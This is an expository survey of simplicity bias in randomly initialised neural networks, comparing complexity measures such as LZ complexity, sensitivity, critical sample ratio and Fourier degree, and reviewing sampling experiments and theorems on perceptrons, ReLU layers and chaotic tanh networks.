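A thousand images have 2^1000 possible two-class labellings, or about 10^301. Random networks will hardly ever produce the same labelling twice unless it is extremely simple, so counting how often each one appears can't give most of the probabilities. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead calculated them from the Gaussian process that describes infinitely wide networks.

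The close agreement described earlier, on ten images from the MNIST digit collection, supports using this substitute. Ten images have only 1,024 possible labellings, so the ten million draws gave an average of about 10,000 for each. However, the plot includes only labellings that appeared in both samples, so it would not show any that the networks produced but the Gaussian process never did, or the reverse.

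The probability of a long labelling under the Gaussian process also has to be approximated. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried two standard methods, the Laplace method and expectation propagation. On the ten digits, the probabilities from both methods correlated with the frequencies they had counted. They went on to use expectation propagation, although its probabilities appeared too high.

On sets of 1,000 inputs, the logarithms of the two estimates differed by less than about 10%. For a labelling with a probability of 10^-100, a 10% error in the logarithm is an error of ten orders of magnitude. The method can therefore distinguish labellings only when their probabilities differ enormously, and a factor of a few thousand is too small.

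For the larger test, they picked 1,000 random photographs from CIFAR-10 and drew 250 sets of random weights for a four-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Each set of weights gave a labelling of the 1,000 photographs. They calculated each labelling's probability from the corresponding Gaussian process and measured its complexity by the critical sample ratio (CSR), the share of photographs that the network would label differently after some small change to the image. The probabilities again varied enormously, and labellings with a lower CSR tended to be more probable.

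This is the same pattern as for Boolean functions, in a system much more like the ones people use, but the evidence is weaker. All 250 labellings came from random networks, so they include few, if any, of the labellings that are very rare under the prior. The probabilities were also calculated rather than counted. The check on ten digits used a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, so it does not directly test how well the Gaussian process describes a finite convolutional network on a thousand photographs.

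## How is simplicity measured, and does the finding depend on the measure?

The sampling experiments used LZ complexity for Boolean functions and the critical sample ratio (CSR) for image classifiers. Both stand in for Kolmogorov complexity, but they measure different properties. LZ complexity is low when the table of outputs is repetitive, and CSR is low when few inputs lie close to a point where the label changes. A function can score low on one and high on the other, so it matters which kind of simplicity random networks are biased towards.

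### Compressing the truth table

To find the LZ complexity of a function, we write its truth table as a string and cut the string into phrases from left to right. Each phrase is the shortest stretch that has not occurred earlier in the string. Dingle and colleagues count the phrases, N_w, and define the complexity of a string x of L bits as

C_LZ(x) = log₂(L) × [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2

The factor log₂(L) is roughly the number of bits it takes to describe one phrase. Averaging over both directions gives the measure more distinct values. Strings of all zeros or all ones get log₂(L) instead, because a program can print one given only its length.

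Take the string 01101001. This is the truth table of parity on three inputs, which outputs 1 when the number of 1s in the input is odd. The first 0 and the first 1 are both new, so each is a phrase. The next bit, 1, has occurred before, but 10 has not, so 10 is the third phrase. After that, 1 and 10 have both occurred, but 100 has not. A single 1 remains and counts as the last phrase:

0 · 1 · 10 · 100 · 1

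The reversed string also has five phrases, so the complexity is 3 × 5 = 15. The function that copies its last input has the table 01010101, which splits into three phrases, 0 · 1 · 010101, because a phrase may overlap the stretch it repeats. Its complexity is 3 × 3 = 9.

The measure is coarse for strings this short. No string of eight bits has more than five phrases, so parity gets the highest possible score. With seven inputs, the string is 128 bits long and parity has 13 phrases, about half as many as the most complex random strings.

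LZ complexity also depends on the order in which we list the inputs, which is not a property of the function. Copying the middle of three input bits gives 00110011, which has four phrases and a complexity of 12, although this function is no more complicated than copying the last bit. If we listed first all the inputs on which a function outputs 0, any function that outputs 0 and 1 equally often would become a block of 0s followed by a block of 1s. Valle Pérez and colleagues list the inputs in numerical order and argue that an order this simple has a negligible effect. Their argument is reasonable for long tables, but less so for very short ones.

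The parsing itself is fast, but the table doubles in length with each extra input and passes a billion entries at 30.

Another way to compress a truth table is to find the shortest Boolean formula for it. Valle Pérez and colleagues reduced each function to an OR of ANDs and counted the operations. Finding the smallest such formula is NP-complete, so in practice the running time grows exponentially. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) could compute this measure only for inputs of up to ten bits.

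The result also depends on which operations the formula can include. Parity on seven inputs needs 64 AND terms, more than almost any other function, but only six operations if XOR is allowed.

### Entropy, sensitivity and the critical sample ratio

Entropy measures how evenly the outputs divide between 0 and 1. If p is the share of inputs with output 1, the entropy is

H(f) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

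One measure of a Boolean function's simplicity is the entropy of its outputs, which depends only on p, the fraction of inputs mapped to 1. Entropy is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split between 0s and 1s. It takes little compute, because p can be estimated from a random sample of inputs. But shuffling the outputs among the inputs leaves entropy unchanged, even if it destroys a simple pattern. For example, a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has the highest possible entropy, although it follows a simple rule.

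Sensitivity measures how often the output changes when we flip one input bit. Write x^(i) for the input x with bit i flipped. The sensitivity at x is the number of bits i for which f(x) ≠ f(x^(i)). Averaging over all inputs and dividing by n gives

S(f) = (1 / (n 2^n)) Σₓ Σᵢ 1[f(x) ≠ f(x^(i))]

Sensitivity is the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the function's output. It doesn't depend on the order in which the inputs are listed, and it can be estimated without the full truth table. For inputs longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 random strings. But a function whose output changes often counts as complex by this measure, even if a short program can compute it.

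For Boolean functions, the critical sample ratio (CSR) is the share of inputs with at least one differently labelled neighbour one bit away. An input with one such neighbour counts as much as an input with seven, which is why Bhattamishra and colleagues call CSR a weaker version of sensitivity. For images, CSR depends heavily on r, the largest change to an image that the researcher allows. CSR is close to 0 when r is tiny, and it reaches 1 when r is large enough, unless the classifier is constant. Researchers can't check every point within r of an image, so they rely on a search that may miss differently labelled points.

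### Fourier degree

If we write bits as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, every Boolean function is a unique weighted sum of products of its inputs:

f(x) = Σ_A c_A ∏_{i in A} xᵢ

Here A runs over all sets of inputs, and the squares of the weights c_A sum to 1. Each product is the parity of the inputs in A. The degree of f is the size of the largest set with a nonzero weight. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) uses degree to approximate K, treating a product of k inputs as a code of length k. Computing all the weights requires the full truth table.

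A single tiny weight on a large set can raise the degree to n. *Random Spiking Neural Networks are Stable and Spectrally Simple* (2025) uses a definition that is less affected by tiny weights, under which a function is simple if most of its squared weight lies on small sets. This is closely related to sensitivity, since n S(f) equals the average size of A, with each set counted in proportion to its squared weight.

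The same link holds when we flip each bit independently with probability η. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this noise multiplies the contribution of a product of k inputs by (1 − 2η)^k. With η = 0.1, the correlation between the noisy and original values is 0.8 for a single input and about 0.21 for a product of seven. A function whose output rarely changes under this noise must therefore have most of its weight on small sets of inputs.

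### Five functions compared

The table applies these measures to functions of seven inputs. Majority outputs 1 if at least four inputs are 1.

| Function | LZ complexity | Entropy | Sensitivity | CSR | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy one input | 21 or 28 | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | 70 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 7 |
| Parity | 91 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Typical random function | up to 179 | about 1 | about 0.5 | about 0.99 | usually 7 |

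All five measures agree only on the constant function. Entropy can't distinguish between the other four functions. CSR is the same for copying one input as for parity, because under both functions every input has a neighbour with a different label. Degree is the same for majority as for parity, although 68% of majority's squared weight lies on single inputs.

The most important disagreement between the measures is over parity. By LZ complexity, parity is much simpler than a random function, but by sensitivity it is more complex, because its sensitivity is twice as high. Generalization complexity, another measure that Valle Pérez and colleagues used, is the share of one-bit input changes that alter the output plus the share of two-bit changes that do. Parity scores 1 + 0 and a random function scores about ½ + ½, so they are about equally complex by this measure.

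### Do the measures agree on random networks?

The measures mostly agree on the functions that random networks compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared LZ complexity, entropy, formula size, generalization complexity and CSR on their sample of 10^8 seven-input networks. All five correlated with one another, though they differed in which regularities they captured. Plots of a function's probability against each of the other four measures resembled the plot for LZ complexity.

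Bhattamishra and colleagues made a similar comparison on 200,000 random sequence models with seven-bit inputs. Sensitivity correlated significantly with formula size, entropy and CSR. Both comparisons rely on scatter plots, which are better evidence that the measures rise together than of how closely they are related.

The basic finding does not depend on the choice of LZ complexity. But correlations across functions sampled from random networks can't show which measure best matches the networks' bias, because random networks rarely compute functions like parity, on which the measures disagree, and near-constant functions score low on nearly every measure.

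Valle Pérez and colleagues tried to separate the measures by training networks on target functions with equally many 0s and 1s, so that entropy was always 1. Test error still rose with LZ complexity and generalization complexity, so the networks' bias involves more than a preference for unbalanced outputs. The networks also beat random guessing on some targets that came from other random networks, even though those targets had the highest LZ complexity. On truly random targets, they did no better than guessing. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias reflects a stronger notion of complexity than LZ.

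Researchers often compare complexity measures on uniformly random strings, nearly all of which are complex, but random networks produce many simple ones. *Beyond Typical Strings* (Erturk, Sharkey and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to sample the simple strings too. The method runs many random walks in parallel, each changing a string one bit at a time while keeping its complexity within a limit set for that walk. Walks with neighbouring limits can swap strings, which keeps them from getting stuck. This lets researchers give every level of complexity equal weight for strings of several hundred bits, whereas listing every string becomes impractical beyond 30 to 40 bits.

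Flipping one bit of a string has similar effects on two versions of LZ complexity, LZ76 and LZ78, when the string is random, but very different effects when it is simple. Both versions compress a string by finding repeated phrases, but LZ78 compares each phrase only with earlier whole phrases. The formula above is based on LZ76. For uniformly random strings of 200 bits, flipping one bit changed either measure by an average of 3.0. When every level of complexity was given equal weight, which makes simple strings count for more, the average change was 7.8 for LZ76, about as much as one phrase adds to the measure, and 36 for LZ78.

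LZ76 also agreed well with context tree weighting, a compression method that works quite differently, by predicting each bit from the bits before it. This supports using LZ76 for random networks and suggests that results based on LZ78 would be less reliable where they matter most. However, Erturk and colleagues sampled strings in general, not truth tables computed by networks.

### Functions with real-valued inputs

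Truth tables don't exist for functions of real numbers, but a function can still vary slowly or quickly. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, evaluated random networks with two inputs on a grid of 64 × 64 points and split the result into waves of different frequencies. Their measure is the average frequency, weighted by the size of each wave:

C(f) = Σₖ |f̃(k)| ‖k‖ / Σₖ |f̃(k)|

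Here f̃(k) is the coefficient of the wave with frequency k. A second measure replaces waves with Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of polynomials of increasing order, and averages the order instead of the frequency. A third rounds the outputs to ten levels and applies LZ compression.

The three measures correlated closely across the random networks tested. LZ complexity also changed very little when the grid was read in zigzags or spirals instead of column by column. This suggests that the choice of input order matters little, though all the orders tested were simple.

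Because the frequency measure is an average, a function with both very low and very high frequencies may get the same score as one with only medium frequencies. Teney and colleagues checked for this and found a single peak in the spectrum of every random network. They also report that different activation functions produce visibly different patterns that none of the measures captures. The bigger obstacle is that the grid, and with it the computation, grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so they used the frequency and polynomial measures only for networks with two inputs.

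*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* avoids the grid by following the network's output along straight lines between pairs of data points. It fits a polynomial along each line and averages the orders of its terms, weighted by the size of their coefficients, to get an "effective degree". Looking only along lines loses little, because a polynomial in many variables almost always keeps its full degree on a randomly chosen line. Across 27 ways of training an image classifier on CIFAR-10, effective degree correlated at 0.94 with the gap between training and test accuracy. The method makes polynomial degree measurable for large networks, but the experiments used trained networks, so they do not show what the prior favours.

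In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) criticize an earlier measure that adds up how much a network's score changes along such lines. If every score becomes ten times larger, so does the measure, although the function is no more complicated. Measures of Boolean functions avoid this problem because they use only the labels. Chang and colleagues instead divide the network's sensitivity to coarse image features by its sensitivity to fine detail. A higher ratio means a stronger simplicity bias.

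In a test on CLIP models, which match images with text, smoothing the activation functions raised the ratio from 1.59 to 2.42 in one model, while the older measure stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. This shows that the ratio is more responsive than the older measure, but unless smoother activations do make the function simpler, the result doesn't confirm that the ratio tracks simplicity.

The ratio also measures a different kind of frequency. Teney and colleagues measure how quickly the output changes as the input changes, whereas Chang and colleagues look at the level of detail within the picture. A classifier that adds up pixels with a checkerboard of positive and negative weights responds only to fine detail, so it would count as complex by the ratio even though it is a polynomial of degree one.

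Other recent work returns to description length. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, estimate the complexity of a trained model by prequential coding, which encodes each label using a learner's predictions from the examples before it. The estimate depends on the learner, because a function that the learner already favours takes fewer bits, so it is a poor independent test of whether networks favour simple functions. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that, for one family of networks, the minimum weight size needed to produce a string is proportional to K/log₂ K in the limit of large K. Like K, this minimum cannot be computed in general.

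### Parity and the meaning of "simple"

Parity has a very short program, which keeps one bit in memory and flips it for every 1 in the input. If short programs were all that mattered, random networks should compute parity fairly often.

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, show why very wide ReLU networks do not. They write the bits as +1 and −1 and use the Gaussian process limit. If two strings of n bits differ in one place, the correlation between the network's scores for them is then at least 1 − 2/n. With seven inputs that is 5/7, so by the formula given earlier for two correlated scores, the two strings get different labels with a probability of at most 25%. Parity on seven inputs requires different labels for all 448 pairs of strings that differ in one bit. With 100 inputs, the probability of different labels for such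 a pair is at most 6.4%.

De Palma and colleagues conclude from their theorems on robustness to bit flips that a randomly initialized network computes parity with probability exponentially small in n. Parity is therefore very rare compared with a constant function, but not necessarily rarer than under a uniform distribution over functions, where every function has probability 2^(−2^n), which shrinks far faster.

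Low sensitivity does imply low K. *Smooth Boolean functions are easy* (Gopalan, Nisan and colleagues, 2015) proves this for maximum sensitivity, s, the largest number of single-bit flips that change the output at any one input. At most s of an input's neighbours can have a different output from it, so the majority output among any 2s + 1 neighbours matches its own. If we know the outputs for every string with at most 2s ones, we can therefore work out those for strings with 2s + 1 ones, then 2s + 2, and so on through the whole table.

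For 20 inputs and s = 2, a list of 6,196 outputs determines all 1,048,576, so K is at most 6,196 bits plus the length of a short program that fills in the rest.

The guarantee is weaker for average sensitivity, the measure researchers usually report in experiments. For example, a function of 20 bits could output random values when the first four bits are all 1, and 0 otherwise. Its average sensitivity is about 0.04, lower than that of copying one input, but describing it takes about 65,000 bits, though this is still only a sixteenth of the full table.

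Low K does not imply low sensitivity, since parity has low K and the highest possible sensitivity. For wide ReLU networks, the evidence therefore supports a narrower meaning of "simple" than "has a short program". These networks favour functions whose output seldom changes when the input changes slightly. Such functions tend to have compressible tables, which is why LZ complexity works well as a measure of the bias. However, many functions with compressible tables are still very unlikely.

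Other architectures can favour a different kind of simplicity. Bhattamishra and colleagues drew ten million small LSTMs, which are recurrent networks that read their input one bit at a time and carry a memory forward. This design suits the short program for parity. On five-bit inputs, about one in 30,000 of the LSTMs computed parity, more than 60,000 times the rate they give for a uniform choice of function. None of ten million random transformers did, so transformers compute parity far less often than these LSTMs, but ten million draws are too few to compare transformers with a uniform choice.

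## What has been proved about the functions of random networks?

Sampling finds only the most common functions of small networks. Proofs can cover inputs of any length and functions too rare to sample, but only for simplified networks, usually a single unit or infinitely wide layers. They also use simplicity measures that are easier to analyse than Kolmogorov complexity, such as the number of inputs labelled 1, the number of bit flips that change a label, and polynomial degree.

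### How many 1s a perceptron outputs

Mingard and colleagues proved in 2019 that a random perceptron without a threshold term is equally likely to output 1 on any number of inputs from 0 to 2^n − 1. If T is that number, then

P(T = t) = 2^(−n) for t = 0, 1, …, 2^n − 1

T can't be 2^n, because the output for the all-zero input is always 0. The theorem requires a continuous distribution of weights that stays the same if we change the sign of any weight. Gaussian and uniform distributions centred on zero both qualify, whatever their width.

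The proof draws the sizes of the weights first and then their signs. Given the sizes, the n signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so all 2^n sign patterns are equally likely. Let A be the set of positions with positive weights, and let J be the total size of those weights. For an input x, let X be the set of positions where x has a 1. The score of x is the total size of the weights at positions in both X and A, minus the total size of the weights at positions in X but not in A.

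Let Y be the set of positions that belong to X or A but not to both. The total size of the weights in Y is J minus the score, so the score is positive exactly when Y's total is less than J. As X runs through all 2^n sets of positions, so does Y. T is therefore the number of sets whose total is less than J. This is A's rank, counting from 0, when we order all the sets from smallest total to largest. Different sign patterns give different sets A and therefore different ranks, so each value of T comes from exactly one sign pattern and has probability 2^(−n).

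For example, if the weights are 1, −2 and 4, the eight sets of their absolute values have totals from 0 to 7. The positive weights add up to 5, so the perceptron outputs 1 on five of its eight inputs.

An even spread over T is very different from a uniform choice of function. With seven inputs, a quarter of random perceptrons output 1 on fewer than 32 of the 128 inputs. A function chosen uniformly from all 2^128 has less than a one in a hundred million chance of doing so, because nearly all functions output 1 on close to 64 inputs.

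The even spread also favours individual functions with low entropy, because few functions output nearly all 0s or nearly all 1s. With five binary inputs, the constant function 0 has a probability of 1/32. Mingard and colleagues found at least 370 perceptron functions that output 1 on exactly 16 of the 32 input combinations. Together these functions also have a probability of 1/32, so their average probability is at most about 1/12,000.

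Functions with few 1s also have short formulas. We can write a function of n input bits as an OR of ANDs, with one AND for each input labelled 1, which takes nt − 1 operations for t ones. If there are fewer 0s than 1s, a similar formula lists the 0s. With seven input bits, the number of 1s, T, is 0, 1, 2, 126 or 127 for about 4% of random perceptrons, and all of these functions need at most 13 AND and OR operations. Fewer than one in a trillion of all Boolean functions of seven bits have formulas that short, so the theorem proves that random perceptrons are biased towards functions with short formulas.

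This bias is limited, though. Half of random perceptrons have an entropy of at least 0.81, and the theorem doesn't show that an orderly function is more probable than a disorderly one with the same number of 1s. There is some evidence that it is. If each weight is uniform between −1 and 1, the function that copies one particular input has probability exactly 2^(−n)/n!. With five inputs, this is about three times the average for functions with 16 ones. With Gaussian weights, the probability estimated from samples is about ten times the average. Mingard and colleagues conjecture that simple functions are more probable because they place simpler conditions on the weights, but have not proved it.

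The result also depends on how we encode the input bits. If we use +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, every perceptron without a threshold term gives opposite inputs opposite scores, so it outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs and the entropy is always 1. In experiments, the bias towards low entropy returned when the threshold terms were large or when ReLU layers were added.

### Adding ReLU layers

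For deeper networks, Mingard and colleagues proved that adding a ReLU layer never raises the average entropy, and that it lowers it unless the scores on all the inputs are already perfectly correlated. The theorem holds for any finite set of inputs, but it assumes infinitely wide layers and Gaussian weights. Its simplest form also assumes that the network has no threshold terms.

The proof follows the correlation ρ between a network's scores on two inputs. One more ReLU layer changes it to

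ρ′ = [√(1 − ρ²) + (π − arccos ρ)ρ] / π

which is greater than ρ whenever ρ is below 1. For two inputs that start out uncorrelated, the correlation is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. The probability that they get the same label rises from 50% to 60%, 66% and 71%. Higher correlations also make it more likely that all the inputs in any given group get a 1. This pushes the number of 1s towards its extremes, where entropy is low. The ReLU function is essential here, since extra layers without an activation function leave the distribution of T exactly as it is for a perceptron.

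When the network has threshold terms, the proof works only if their standard deviation is above 1 or the network has enough layers. A formula that De Palma and colleagues give for strings of +1 and −1 implies that neither condition is necessary for those inputs. All such strings have the same length as vectors, so adding a shared threshold term to the scores of two strings can only raise the correlation between the scores.

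The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size. It also doesn't cover convolutional networks, although samples of 100,000 such networks also gave lopsided labels to 100 digits or photographs. Lower entropy doesn't always help a learner, because many real tasks have about as many 1s as 0s.

### How many bit flips change the label

De Palma and colleagues proved two theorems about how far we can move from an input before its label changes. They write bits as +1 and −1 and treat the network as a Gaussian process. For ReLU networks with long inputs, the nearest string with a different label is on average at least

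√(n / (2π ln n))

flips away, which is 4.8 flips for n = 1,000. If we instead flip bits in a random order, the average number of flips needed is at least a fixed fraction of n.

For a uniformly random function of n bits, the nearest string with a different label is about 1 bit flip away on average, and flipping randomly chosen bits in sequence takes about 2 flips on average to reach a different label, however large n is. Each string's label is an independent coin toss, so at least one of the n strings a single flip away almost certainly has a different label, and each new string in a random sequence of flips has a one-half chance of having one.

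Both theorems depend on how little a single flip changes the network's score. Let Q be the variance of the score, and let F(x·y/n) be the correlation between the scores on x and y, where x·y is the sum of the products of their bits. If y differs from x in one bit, x·y/n is 1 − 2/n, and the variance of the change in score is

2Q[1 − F(1 − 2/n)] ≈ 4Q F′(1)/n

For ReLU networks, the slope F′(1) is at most 1, so flipping one bit typically changes the score by at most 2√(Q/n). The typical score is about √Q. With 1,000 bits, one flip therefore typically changes the score by at most about 6% of its typical size.

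If successive changes were independent, the change in the score after h random flips would have a variance of 4hQ/n. The variance reaches Q at h = n/4, or 250 flips for n = 1,000. This estimate is rough, and the theorem doesn't give a value for the fraction of n. The proof shows that, for long inputs, the score follows a continuous random curve as the flips accumulate, so a score that starts away from zero takes some time to reach it.

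The nearest string with a different label is much closer than this because there are so many strings at each distance. Suppose the score on x is z√Q, with z positive, and take F′(1) = 1. A string h flips away then has a different label with probability roughly exp(−nz²/(8h)), and there are roughly exp(½h ln n) such strings when h is of the order of √n. The product of these two quantities is the expected number of strings at distance h with a different label, and it reaches about 1 at h = (z/2)√(n/ln n). Averaging this distance over z gives the formula above.

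At shorter distances, the expected number of strings with a different label tends to zero, so almost certainly none exist. At longer distances, the expected number tends to infinity. This doesn't quite prove that most networks have such a string, because a few networks with a huge number of such strings could produce the same average. So the lower limit on the distance is better established than its exact value.

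Simulations support both results. For each input length n, De Palma and colleagues drew 1,000 random ReLU networks with two hidden layers as wide as the input. For inputs of about 100 bits or more, the distance to the nearest differently labelled string was proportional to √(n/ln n), with a measured prefactor of 0.405 and a predicted one of 0.399. The number of random bit flips needed to change the label was about 0.33n, which would be around 330 for n = 1,000.

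The theorems can't explain the experiments on seven-input networks. At n = 7, the formula puts the nearest differently labelled string 0.76 flips away, but the distance can't be less than 1. Even with 50 bits, an exhaustive search found such a string one flip away from 45% of the random inputs.

These theorems also describe an average input, and some inputs are much closer to a change of label. For n = 1,000, about 13% of inputs have scores so close to zero that the predicted distance is less than one flip. The proof described earlier, that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, needs a limit on sensitivity at every input. The theorems don't provide one, so that proof doesn't support De Palma and colleagues' statement that all functions this robust have low Kolmogorov complexity.

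For other activation functions, the two distances grow with n in the same way, but they can be much shorter. With tanh, F′(1) can grow exponentially with the number of layers, so a few flips may change the label in a deep network unless the input is extremely long.

### Which polynomial degrees dominate

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, divide the variance of a random network's score among polynomial degrees. They assume infinitely wide, fully connected layers and bits written as +1 and −1. The kernel for two n-bit inputs x and y then has the form Φ(x·y/n).

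Flipping the same bit in both x and y doesn't change this kernel. Because of this symmetry, its eigenfunctions are the products of inputs introduced earlier as the terms of a Boolean function's Fourier expansion. A random network's score is therefore

f(x) = Σ_A √μ_|A| · ω_A · ∏_{i in A} xᵢ

where A runs over all sets of inputs, |A| is the number of inputs in A, and the ω_A are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The eigenvalue μ_k is the expected squared weight of each product of k inputs, and it is the same for all of them:

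μ_k = average over all x of x₁x₂⋯x_k Φ((x₁ + … + xₙ)/n)

There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n inputs to multiply together, so the products of degree k account for a share C(n, k)μ_k/Φ(1) of the total variance. If the low degrees account for most of the variance, a low-degree polynomial approximates a typical network's score well.

Yang and Salman also proved that, for long inputs, the share of degree k approaches the coefficient of t^k in the Taylor series of Φ(t)/Φ(1). For ReLU networks without threshold terms, this gives the following shares:

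| Hidden layers | Constant | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 50% | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 49% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| 3 | 60% | 20% | 11% | 9% |

The low degrees clearly dominate. The constant term's share equals the correlation that two initially uncorrelated inputs reach after the same number of layers (0.32, 0.49 and 0.60), so this calculation agrees with the theorem on entropy. The share of the higher degrees also rises at first, so adding a layer doesn't make the score simpler in every respect.

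Threshold terms can make the constant even more dominant. In a seven-input ReLU network with two hidden layers and a variance setting of 2 for both weights and threshold terms, the constant accounts for more than 80% of the variance. When Yang and Salman drew 10,000 finite ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 40 units, more than 10% of them computed the same function.

The low degrees do not always dominate. Yang and Salman also tested erf, an S-shaped activation function like tanh. Without threshold terms, these networks give opposite scores to opposite inputs, so every even degree has eigenvalue zero. With two hidden layers, most of the variance is in degree one, but that share falls as the weights get larger. At a weight variance of 4, none of the 10,000 sampled functions appeared twice.

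With 32 layers and the same weight variance, all the nonzero eigenvalues were equal. Such a random network is equally likely to compute any of the 2^64 seven-input functions that give opposite labels to opposite inputs. Degree three has 55% of the variance and degree one only 11%, because there are 35 products of three inputs but seven single inputs. So no theorem can show that every architecture has a strong simplicity bias regardless of how its weights are drawn.

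What Yang and Salman could prove for every activation function is much weaker:

μ₀ ≥ μ₂ ≥ μ₄ ≥ … and μ₁ ≥ μ₃ ≥ μ₅ ≥ …

The expected squared weight of a product of three inputs is thus never greater than that of a single input. But these inequalities also hold when the eigenvalues are equal, so they don't rule out a network with no bias toward some odd functions over others.

The eigenvalues also describe the score before it becomes a label. If the score contains only degree-one terms, the network labels its inputs as a perceptron would. A perceptron with equal positive weights on seven inputs and no bias computes their majority function, which has degree seven. A low-degree score can therefore produce a high-degree label function, and the shares of variance don't give the probability of any particular function.

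### What remains unproved

No theorem shows that P(f) is proportional to 2^(−K(f)) for a realistic network. The relation is false for wide, fully connected ReLU networks. Their probability of computing parity on n bits is exponentially small in n, but the length of parity's shortest program grows only logarithmically with n, so 2^(−K) shrinks no faster than a power of n. For these networks, 2^(−K) can at best be an upper limit on P(f).

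The closest recent result is in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), which proves an exact correspondence between a simplified, discrete type of network and Boolean formulas written as an OR of ANDs. The prior of these networks exponentially favours functions with short formulas of this kind. But the length of such a formula can be very different from K, as it is for parity.

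*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) asks when random weights behave like random programs. Bushnaq proves an error bound for a learner that starts from uniformly distributed weights, in which the penalty for a function depends on the volume of weights that approximately produce it. Replacing that volume with program length would require a proof that a network can simulate any short program with only a fixed overhead. Bushnaq thinks this is probably false for arbitrary architectures, since many can't simulate a general computer. Transformers that write out intermediate steps can, but Bushnaq has not found a proof of the fixed overhead for them.

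The theorems on ReLU layers, bit flips and eigenvalues all assume infinitely wide, fully connected layers, so they don't cover the convolutional networks and transformers that people use for photographs and text. Exact probabilities of individual functions are available only in special cases, such as the constant function of a perceptron. Berchenko, and Buzaglo and colleagues, also prove theorems about random networks that fit a training set. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* draws an argument from these theorems that requires only that the target function have a large enough prior probability.

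## What sets the strength of the bias, and what happens when it is weakened?

Complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones, so the practical effect of the bias depends on whether the probability of each function falls with complexity as fast as the number of functions grows.

### Probability against numbers

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so about 2^K functions have Kolmogorov complexity K. Suppose that each of them has a probability proportional to 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The prior over complexity, P(K), is the total probability that a random network computes some function of complexity K. It equals the number of such functions times the probability of each:

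P(K) ∝ 2^K × 2^(−αK) = 2^((1−α)K)

If α = 1, the two factors cancel and P(K) is flat. With 128-bit truth tables, a random network is then as likely to compute a function of complexity 10 as one of complexity 120, although 2^110 times as many functions have complexity 120.

If α = 0.8, P(K) grows as 2^(0.2K), which is a factor of 2^25.6 over 128 bits. The simplest function is still about 7 × 10^30 times as probable as any single function of complexity 128, but there are so many functions of that complexity that together they are about 50 million times as likely as the simplest. Only about one random network in 7,000 computes a function with a complexity of 64 or less.

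A bias can also be too strong. With α = 1.2, the bias favours simple functions 50 million to one, and a learner would hardly ever find a complex function, even if the data required one.

Zipf's law, which roughly describes the sampled probabilities of seven-input functions, corresponds to α = 1. If we rank functions from simplest to most complex, a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K, so a probability proportional to 2^(−K) is inversely proportional to rank.

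These formulas assume that K is the true complexity in bits. Mingard and colleagues note that LZ complexity stretches the upper end of the scale, so we can't determine α directly from a plot of probability against LZ complexity. But we can easily measure P(K) directly by sampling many networks, computing the complexity of each one's function and making a histogram.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

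Earlier studies argued that the bias explains generalization, but they could hardly change the bias, so some other property of the networks might have explained it. Mingard and colleagues (2025) point out this weakness and avoid it by using networks whose bias they can weaken.

These are the seven-input, ten-layer tanh networks from the sampling experiments. Their weights come from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ_w² divided by the layer's width, so σ_w sets the overall scale of the weights. This scale affects the prior of tanh networks because a tanh unit's output levels off near −1 or 1 when its input is large in magnitude.

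In the extreme case of very large weights, wide layers and no threshold terms, almost every unit outputs −1 or 1, depending only on the sign of its weighted sum. If a unit's sums for two inputs have correlation ρ, the formula given earlier for matching signs implies that its outputs have correlation 2 arcsin(ρ)/π. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.9, the correlation falls to 0.71 after one layer, 0.51 after two, 0.34 after three and less than 0.02 after ten. A deep network of this kind therefore labels two very similar inputs almost independently. ReLU layers instead push the correlation towards 1.

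Networks that amplify small differences between inputs in this way are in the chaotic regime. In the ordered regime, differences between inputs shrink from layer to layer until all inputs look alike. For tanh networks without threshold terms, the border lies at σ_w = 1, as Mingard, Rees and colleagues explain in the supplement to the published paper. Threshold terms add the same amount to the sums for every input, which pushes networks toward the ordered regime. The experiments mostly used small threshold terms, so σ_w = 1 is in the ordered regime, while σ_w = 8 is deep in the chaotic regime.

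In their 2023 preprint, Mingard and colleagues prove that the bias disappears in the limit of infinite width, infinite depth and infinitely large weights. The scores on different inputs become uncorrelated, so each of the m inputs gets its label by an independent coin toss and every function has probability 2^(−m). Yang and Salman had already seen the bias fade in deep erf networks with large weights. Mingard and colleagues leave open how quickly the bias fades as networks approach the limit.

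### A flat prior and a tilted one

In samples of 10^8 random networks, the distribution of function complexity, P(K), was nearly flat at a weight scale of σ_w = 1. At σ_w = 8, it rose steeply towards complex functions, and no function appeared more than once. Larger weights and additional layers both shifted the distribution further towards complex functions. The two settings showed the same contrast when complexity was measured by entropy or by the length of a Boolean formula.

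The σ_w = 8 network is still strongly biased toward simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. The average probability is 2^(−128), so each of the simplest functions has a probability of around 3 × 10^(−14). In the formula above, that corresponds to an α of roughly two thirds.

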